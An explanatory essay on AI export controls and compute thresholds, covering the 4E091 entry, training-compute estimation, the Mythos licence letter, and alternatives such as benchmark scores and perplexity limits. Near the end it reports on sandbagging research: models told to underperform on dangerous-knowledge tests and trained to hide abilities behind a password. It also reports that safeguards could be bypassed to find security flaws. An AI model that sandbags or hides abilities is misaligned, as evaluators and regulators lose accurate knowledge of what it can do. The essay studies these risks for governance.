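From January 2025 to November 2026, entry 4E091 of the American control list covered the weights of any unpublished AI model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on chips and data centres usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the rule's export controls on AI models as the first ever.

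The entry's control parameter was training compute, and it named no function, technique or design purpose. A model that designs missiles and a model that writes poems would have had the same status if their developers had used the same number of operations to train them. The entry used the word "parameters" only as engineers do, to mean a model's weights. The drafters left "artificial intelligence model" undefined, but this mattered little because hardly any other software learns values from so many operations.

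### How to estimate training compute

Under the entry's technical notes, a developer counts the operations in pre-training, when a new model learns from a very large body of data, and in all later training, such as fine-tuning. The count excludes collecting and preparing the data. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas the American measure of chip performance takes precision into account.

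The notes work through the simplest case, a network with one layer that connects every input to every output. If the layer has N weights, each example requires two passes:

- In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. This takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations.
- In the backward pass, it works out how to change each weight to reduce the error, and how the error depends on each input. This takes about twice as much work, or 4N operations.

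The total is 6N operations per example. With D examples, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The formula is a good approximation for real models because most of their arithmetic is multiplying numbers by weights.

Two models from Meta show how it works. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion weights, Llama 3.1 405B, that the company trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

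6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Later that year Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Both are below the American line of 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU's AI Act draws a line at 10<sup>25</sup>, and there they fall on opposite sides.

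N can be easy to get wrong because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Someone who used the full 671 billion would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

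A model's size doesn't show how much compute went into it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* If a model of that size used all its weights for every token, its training would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after 6 trillion tokens. If it used one weight in twenty, reaching that total would take 119 trillion tokens.

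The formula also leaves out some of the computation in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model writes many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing each token of those answers takes about 2N operations, even if the developer never trains on it. The American notes called for counting "all steps" of later training, which would seem to include these operations. A company that only multiplied its pre-training figures would miss them.

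### Training on another model's output

A developer could try to get under a compute threshold by using a form of distillation in which a smaller "student" model learns from text written by a large "teacher" model. This can give the student much of the teacher's ability for far less compute.

4E091 included a rule for models ("students") trained on data generated by another model (the "teacher"). If more than 10 percent of a student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher, the developer had to add the operations the teacher used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher as well.

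Suppose a company trains a student model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The teacher model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and another 10<sup>24</sup> to generate the text, which the company keeps private.

| Share of the student's training that uses the teacher's text | Teacher's weights | Total for the student | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Unpublished | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
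| 30% | Published | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 30% | Unpublished | 1.11 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

In the last row, the company would have needed a licence to export the student but not the teacher, which took only 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Students are usually weaker than their teachers, so the rule could have covered the less capable of the two. The company could also have avoided the extra count by publishing the teacher's text. Officials would have had to rely on the company's records, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what share of its training data came from another model.

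### Published models and a line that could only rise

The entry exempted open-weight models, in line with the general exemption for published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of letting small companies and independent researchers use open models outweighed the risks "for now".

People often train open-weight models further and keep the result private. The entry exempted these versions too, provided the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (The rule's explanatory preamble has 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.) The reference amount was an estimate of how many operations it would take to match the best published model, so the percentage would have set the limit only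 once that estimate passed 10<sup>26</sup>.

The same estimate could also move the main threshold. Officials would have had to:

1. identify the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used tests;
2. estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods;
3. exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

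If the estimate came to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would no longer need a licence. The drafters reasoned that nobody has much cause to steal a model when they can download a better one for free. To give exporters certainty, they added that the estimate should not fall as training methods improved, so the threshold could only rise.

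This made a simple threshold hard to apply. The threshold was a number of operations, but finding its current value required comparing test results. An exporter could rely on official guidance, if the government had issued any, or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify the model. Otherwise it would have had to estimate what it would take to reproduce a competitor's work. National Law Review expected companies to find the comparison difficult.

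An average of general tests can also hide the ability that worries a government. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside a web browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, did so on about 20. Under 4E091, an open model that did well on general tests could have raised the control threshold enough to exempt closed models that were much better at breaking into computers.

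### Why 10<sup>26</sup>?

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the compute. But the consensus it described was only that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers often change their architectures and methods, so the claim supports comparing two models of the same design better than it supports comparing models from different companies or years.

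Officials chose this threshold for two reasons. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to make it considerably easier to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Models below the threshold were already available from foreign sources and stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

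The second reason had little to do with danger. The bureau left out existing models below 10<sup>26</sup> even though it wrote that they had already "shown concerning capabilities". Goodman and colleagues had used the same reasoning in the 1990s to set the lower bound for a limit on supercomputers. A threshold of this kind marks the point where control becomes practical, which may not be the point where harmful ability begins.

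xAI released Grok 3, one of the next generation of models, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had trained it with between 4 and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### The removal of the entry

Exporters never had to comply with 4E091. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

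The rule's text stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after that announcement, though many accounts treat the announcement as the rule's end. In May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the congressional auditors at GAO, examined the announcement and found that the rule was still legally in effect. The department told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. Officials deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

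The rule that deleted it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tries to limit large training runs by foreign customers without classifying the models they produce. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 758 Nvidia H200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would need nearly 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> training operations and more than ten years for 10<sup>26</sup>.

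### The letter about Mythos and Fable

While 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, the government restricted two AI models without using any threshold. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing its new Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. American export law lets officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter.

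According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this came about after another American company reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of his letter. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

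The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, citing a review of "the diversion risks now presented", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

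| | Entry 4E091 | The letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How it identified models | At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | By name |
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anthropic, and later journalists who obtained copies |
| What it restricted | Copies of the weights | The models, including use over the internet |
| Foreign employees of American companies | Exempt | Covered, including Anthropic's own |
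| Effect in practice | Never enforced | Both models went offline worldwide |

Naming the models let officials act within days of a warning and respond to an observed ability. A compute threshold could not have tracked these events, because bypassing a model's safeguards gives people access to abilities it already has, without further training. The official grounds for lifting the restriction, safeguards and the risk of diversion, also had nothing to do with training compute. Even if fully enforced, 4E091 would have left foreign customers free to use the models over the internet, because it applied only to copies of the weights.

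But no other developer could tell from the letter whether its models might be next. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. The company maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, called the decision a "significant new application" of export powers and raised questions about what it meant for the rest of the industry. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

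The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

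On the day Lutnick eased the restriction, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, a system was emerging in which the government controls the release of the most advanced models. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method. Once officials know which technical parameters concern them, they could publish an entry under the temporary procedure they used in 2020 for software that analyses geospatial imagery. Developers would then at least know the thresholds.

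### Compute thresholds in AI laws

Compute thresholds have lasted longer in AI safety laws than on export control lists. The safety laws put duties on developers and do not restrict who may receive a model.

| Law | Threshold | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The developer may argue that its model does not belong in the class | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
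| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The fullest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in a class of models with "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this class, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. It can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

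California's law counts the compute used in the original training together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year. Because the heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute, a small company is exempt from them even if it trains a very large model.

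Legislators also had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The American export entry had set the limit at a quarter, or a fixed amount if that was higher. No scientific finding shows that either fraction is the right one, and a company can change a model's behaviour considerably with far less training than either.

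### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most detailed case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is currently the best measure for a first selection of general-purpose models, because it roughly correlates with risk and has several practical advantages.

One advantage of training compute is that developers plan it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this when it noted that developers of advanced models start with a "compute budget". A regulator can therefore know months in advance that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and the developer can prepare.

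Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. An H200 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so 30,000 of them would need about 97 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $140 million, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $14 million. University groups and most start-ups do not spend that much on a single training run, so they would not need lawyers to tell them whether the rule applies.

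Outsiders can check a model's training compute to some extent, because large training runs are hard to hide. Training compute also contributes directly to a model's quality, so a developer that uses less just to avoid the rule will normally end up with a worse model. Compute is therefore harder to sacrifice than a chip's connection speed or 64-bit performance.

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter, to find models that deserve closer examination, and deciding on safety measures by other means. They do not think compute can measure risk precisely. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a filter than including a harmless one, because regulators can clear the harmless model at the next step but won't look at the dangerous one again.

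### How smaller training runs catch up

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that training compute thresholds will miss a growing number of the models of concern. Hooker writes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Four developments weaken this relationship.

**Better training methods.** Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the data would also fit a halving time anywhere from five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. A threshold fixed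 at 10<sup>26</sup> would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

Meta presented Llama 3.3 as performing about as well on text as its 405-billion-weight model, although it took only a sixth of the compute, and the European threshold lies between the two models' compute totals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives a larger example. It compares the smallest models that scored above 60 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 2022 the smallest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. By the 6ND formula, compute fell by a factor of more than 30, from 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is a smaller drop than the one in size.

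**Distillation.** Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini partly on text written by other models, so its own training compute leaves out some of the compute behind its ability. 4E091 had a rule for this, with the loopholes described above. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly, covering any model distilled from one above the threshold if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. That rule accounts for abilities a model gets from its teacher, but it misses cheaper distillation, which is the kind that spreads most easily.

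**More effort after pre-training.** In 2025 DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1, which solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and reported results comparable to OpenAI's o1. The company said that training V3 cost about $5.6 million and the additional training for R1 cost $294,000. The extra training hardly changed the total compute, which was well below 10<sup>25</sup>, but it greatly improved the model's results in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had also released a better model that took less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch expected this to be temporary because OpenAI would eventually scale up the new methods too.

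Users can also get better results from a model by using more compute when they run it. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Making 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, with 20,000 tokens for each, takes 20,000 times as many. Extra attempts help most when a computer can check them automatically, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works. The training total doesn't include this compute, and the developer may not know in advance how much its customers will use.

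**Specialised models.** A model built for one task needs much less compute than a general one. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, which designs proteins, with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither 4E091 nor the laws in the table have a separate threshold for biological models.

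These objections are strongest against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. They matter less if the aim is to have the developers of the very largest models report what they are doing, since the most capable general models still tend to come from companies with enormous amounts of compute. Those companies can also use more efficient training methods in their bigger training runs, so such methods let others catch up with last year's best models without necessarily closing the gap to this year's.

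### A fixed line or a moving one

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models. When EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in late 2023, only a handful of models had reached it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

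Over time, a fixed compute threshold leads to two kinds of error. It still covers models that have become ordinary, and it misses models below it that new methods have made as capable as the ones the rule was written for. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite.

Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes. Kumar and Manning tested one version, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with a small staff could manage that many, and nobody would have to renegotiate the threshold.

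Whether a compute threshold should rise over time depends on what the rule is for. An export control is meant to deny a rival something it cannot get elsewhere, so there is little reason for it to cover a model once a better one is free to download. 4E091's rising threshold followed that logic. A safety law is meant to prevent harm, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous after a larger model appears. A rising threshold in a safety law would exempt models just as they became cheap enough for many more people to train.

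The EU can designate models below its compute threshold, which is one way to cover models of concern that the threshold leaves out. To designate one, the Commission needs evidence of what that model can do, and much of that evidence has to come from tests.

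## Could accuracy or test scores serve as the threshold?

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A compute threshold at that level would have missed them. A regulator could instead set the threshold on a model's measured performance, as control lists already do for some physical goods, of which machine tools are the best example.

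### Measuring a machine tool

A machine tool cuts metal or another hard material into shape. If the tool is numerically controlled, a computer moves the cutter or the workpiece along several axes, and the precision of those movements limits the precision of the finished part.

Some lists measure this by positioning accuracy, or how far the machine stops from where it should. A British schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers certain tools accurate to 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or better under the 1988 version of a test from ISO, the international standards body. The main dual-use entry now uses "unidirectional positioning repeatability", how closely a machine returns to the same spot when it approaches from the same direction.

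Under ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014), the tester sends each axis to a series of positions several times and measures where it stops. The repeatability at each position is:

R = 4 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the stops, a measure of how widely they scatter. The result for the axis is the value at its worst position. The tester does this for both directions of travel, and the list uses the smaller result.

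Suppose a lathe's average error grows steadily along an axis, from zero at one end to 12 micrometres at the other, and its stops scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 micrometres. Its repeatability is 0.8 micrometres. Its accuracy, which spans the whole range of errors including the scatter, is 12.8. If the owner loads a correction table into the controller, the average error disappears and the accuracy improves to 0.8, but the repeatability stays the same. A seller could therefore get around a limit on accuracy, the older measure, but not one on repeatability, by shipping an uncorrected lathe and letting the buyer correct it with software.

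The lists also specify how to turn measurements into a single number. The builder tests five machines of the same model, and the average for each axis becomes the stated value for that model. Under a note in a 2019 text from the Council of the European Union, builders disregard measurement uncertainty, so they compare one number with the threshold. The EU and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department both require the builder to confirm its figures every 18 months if a model narrowly misses the threshold, with an axis within 0.7 micrometres of it.

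This works for three reasons:

- Builders everywhere can follow the same published test.
- The machine that leaves the factory is the one that the builder tested, or a near copy.
- A second tester who repeats the measurements should get nearly the same result.

Thermal detectors failed the first of these conditions because negotiators in 2004 could not agree on how to measure detectivity. Machine builders also gain little by cheating with a worse machine, because customers pay for precision.

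A model's score depends on the test data and on how the tester sets the model up, even though its weights, unlike a lathe, don't wear out.

### Facial recognition has several error rates

SIPRI suggested a control list entry for facial recognition with parameters, which would require someone to choose a measure of performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided that choice in July 2024, when it proposed to list facial recognition systems by purpose rather than error rate, covering those specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

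A facial recognition program compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score. The user decides how high the score must be to count as a match. With a low cutoff, the program rarely misses a genuine match but often confuses two different people. A higher cutoff has the opposite effect. A hypothetical program might perform like this:

| Cutoff | Different people wrongly matched | Genuine matches missed |
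|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 6% |

An entry covering programs that miss fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine matches would require a licence for this program at the low cutoff but not at the other two, and the buyer could change the cutoff in seconds. The entry would have to fix one error rate and limit the other. For example, it could cover programs that miss fewer than 2 percent of genuine matches when they confuse no more than one pair of strangers in 100,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, compares programs this way.

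Even with a fixed cutoff, a program's error rate depends on the photographs used to test it. In NIST's tests, one leading program had an error rate of 0.1 percent on good police photographs and 9.3 percent on pictures of people not posing for the camera. Error rates also depend on who is in the photographs. For a 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST tested 189 programs on about 18 million images. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces.

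A regulator could require everyone to use the same photographs, just as machine builders use the same ISO test. But if the regulator published the photographs, an exporter could train a program to do badly on them to avoid a licence. If the regulator kept them secret, exporters could not classify their own products and would have to submit each one for testing.

### The same detector can be right 9 or 92 percent of the time

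Another difficulty arises even when everyone agrees on a detector's error rates. Suppose a program looks for a certain type of vehicle in aerial photographs. It has a sensitivity of 99 percent, meaning that it raises an alarm for 99 percent of the vehicles it is looking for. Its specificity is also 99 percent, so it correctly ignores 99 percent of everything else. The share of its alarms that are right is:

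share right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of objects that are targets. For 100,000 objects, the numbers are:

| | One object in 1,000 is a target | One object in 10 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
| Other objects | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9.0% | 91.7% |

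The program is the same in both columns. When targets are rare, even a small error rate among the many other objects produces more false alarms than there are targets. For 92 percent of its alarms to be correct in the first case, the program would need a specificity of about 99.99 percent.

An entry therefore cannot sensibly use the share of correct alarms as its parameter, because that share depends on where the customer points the camera. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all objects that a program classifies correctly, is even worse, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 percent in the first case. Sensitivity and specificity are better parameters because they don't depend directly on how common targets are, though both can still change with weather, terrain and camouflage.

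### General models outgrow their tests

Unlike a vehicle detector, a general model has more than one task. Developers test general models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and these can stop being useful within a few years.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93 percent. A legal threshold of 85 percent would have singled out GPT-4 in early 2023. Two years later, the leading models all scored between 85 and about 93 percent, too close together to be distinguished by the test.

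The non-profit METR tests models on practical jobs, mostly in software and research. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human professional would take to do the jobs that the model completes half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) said that the latest models could already do most of its tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The machine-tool rules can disregard measurement uncertainty because it is small. Under a 12-hour threshold for AI, the confidence interval for Mythos Preview would have included values on both sides, so whether it needed a licence would have depended on how the rules treated uncertainty. By November,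 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

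expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Researchers can add a harder benchmark whenever an old one stops being useful, as long as some models have been tested on both, so the scale can outlast any single test. But like any average, it can hide one dangerous skill. A regulator would also have to freeze a version of the scale, because new results can change the estimates for old models.

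### Prompts, tools and deliberate failure

A model's score also depends on how it is tested. A tester can ask for an answer immediately or let the model work through the problem, search the web, run code and try again. Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. An entry based on test scores would have to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Even then, customers might find a combination that raises the score after the exporter had classified the model.

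Testers with limited access are especially likely to underestimate a model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about that model's release, suggested that the British government's AI institute had received only shallow access to it. Users would have more time and could use techniques invented later, so they might draw out dangerous abilities that the institute had missed.

A licence threshold based on test scores gives developers a reason to want low scores. It is easier to make a model do badly on a test than to make a lathe imprecise, and the model can still work well for customers. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on general knowledge hardly changed. The researchers also trained models to hide an ability until the user typed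 a password. A developer could use such a model to score below the threshold, then send the buyer the password.

To check for a hidden ability, inspectors can read the training code and data, or train a copy of the model further to see whether the ability quickly returns. Both methods require far more access than a customs officer or an ordinary buyer has.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

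In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that involves no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each actual next token. For N tokens:

loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

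perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Lower loss and perplexity are better. If the model gives the right token a probability of one-half every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. If the probability is one-quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of data, so progress in prediction matters most. Perplexity also reflects gains in training efficiency, which training compute does not.

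According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

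Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit or name anyone to enforce it. The proposal is for an agreement among companies, and no export control list uses perplexity.

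Perplexity has some of the strengths of the ISO test, since a tester who runs the same weights on the same text should get nearly the same result. Comparing models from different companies is harder. Scores vary with the data and with the way a model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.9 each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.125 each. The second looks worse per token, but both have a total loss of 225. A rule could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. It would also need a shared text that no developer had trained on, whereas OpenAI used its own private code.

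### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that has produced much of the recent progress. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. Faisal reports these figures:

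| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A control list would also face the problem that companies export the finished model, while the number describes an earlier version that customers may never see.

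The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. They could change the training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler version or disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

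Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues raise some of the same problems as Kaplan but still favour the proposal as it stands, provided a sensible outside body judges compliance. They argue that even an incomplete limit would slow development, and hope developers would strengthen it over time. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary limit on the largest companies, but a weaker one of a licence threshold, because a licensing officer has to decide about the particular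 model that someone wants to export.

### The case for testing dangerous abilities directly

Kaplan would track loss alongside the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Unlike compute or perplexity, tests of finished models can detect an ability whether it came from a larger training run, a better method, another model's output or a new tool.

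Tests can also focus on the harm that worries a government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Such trials need many participants. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

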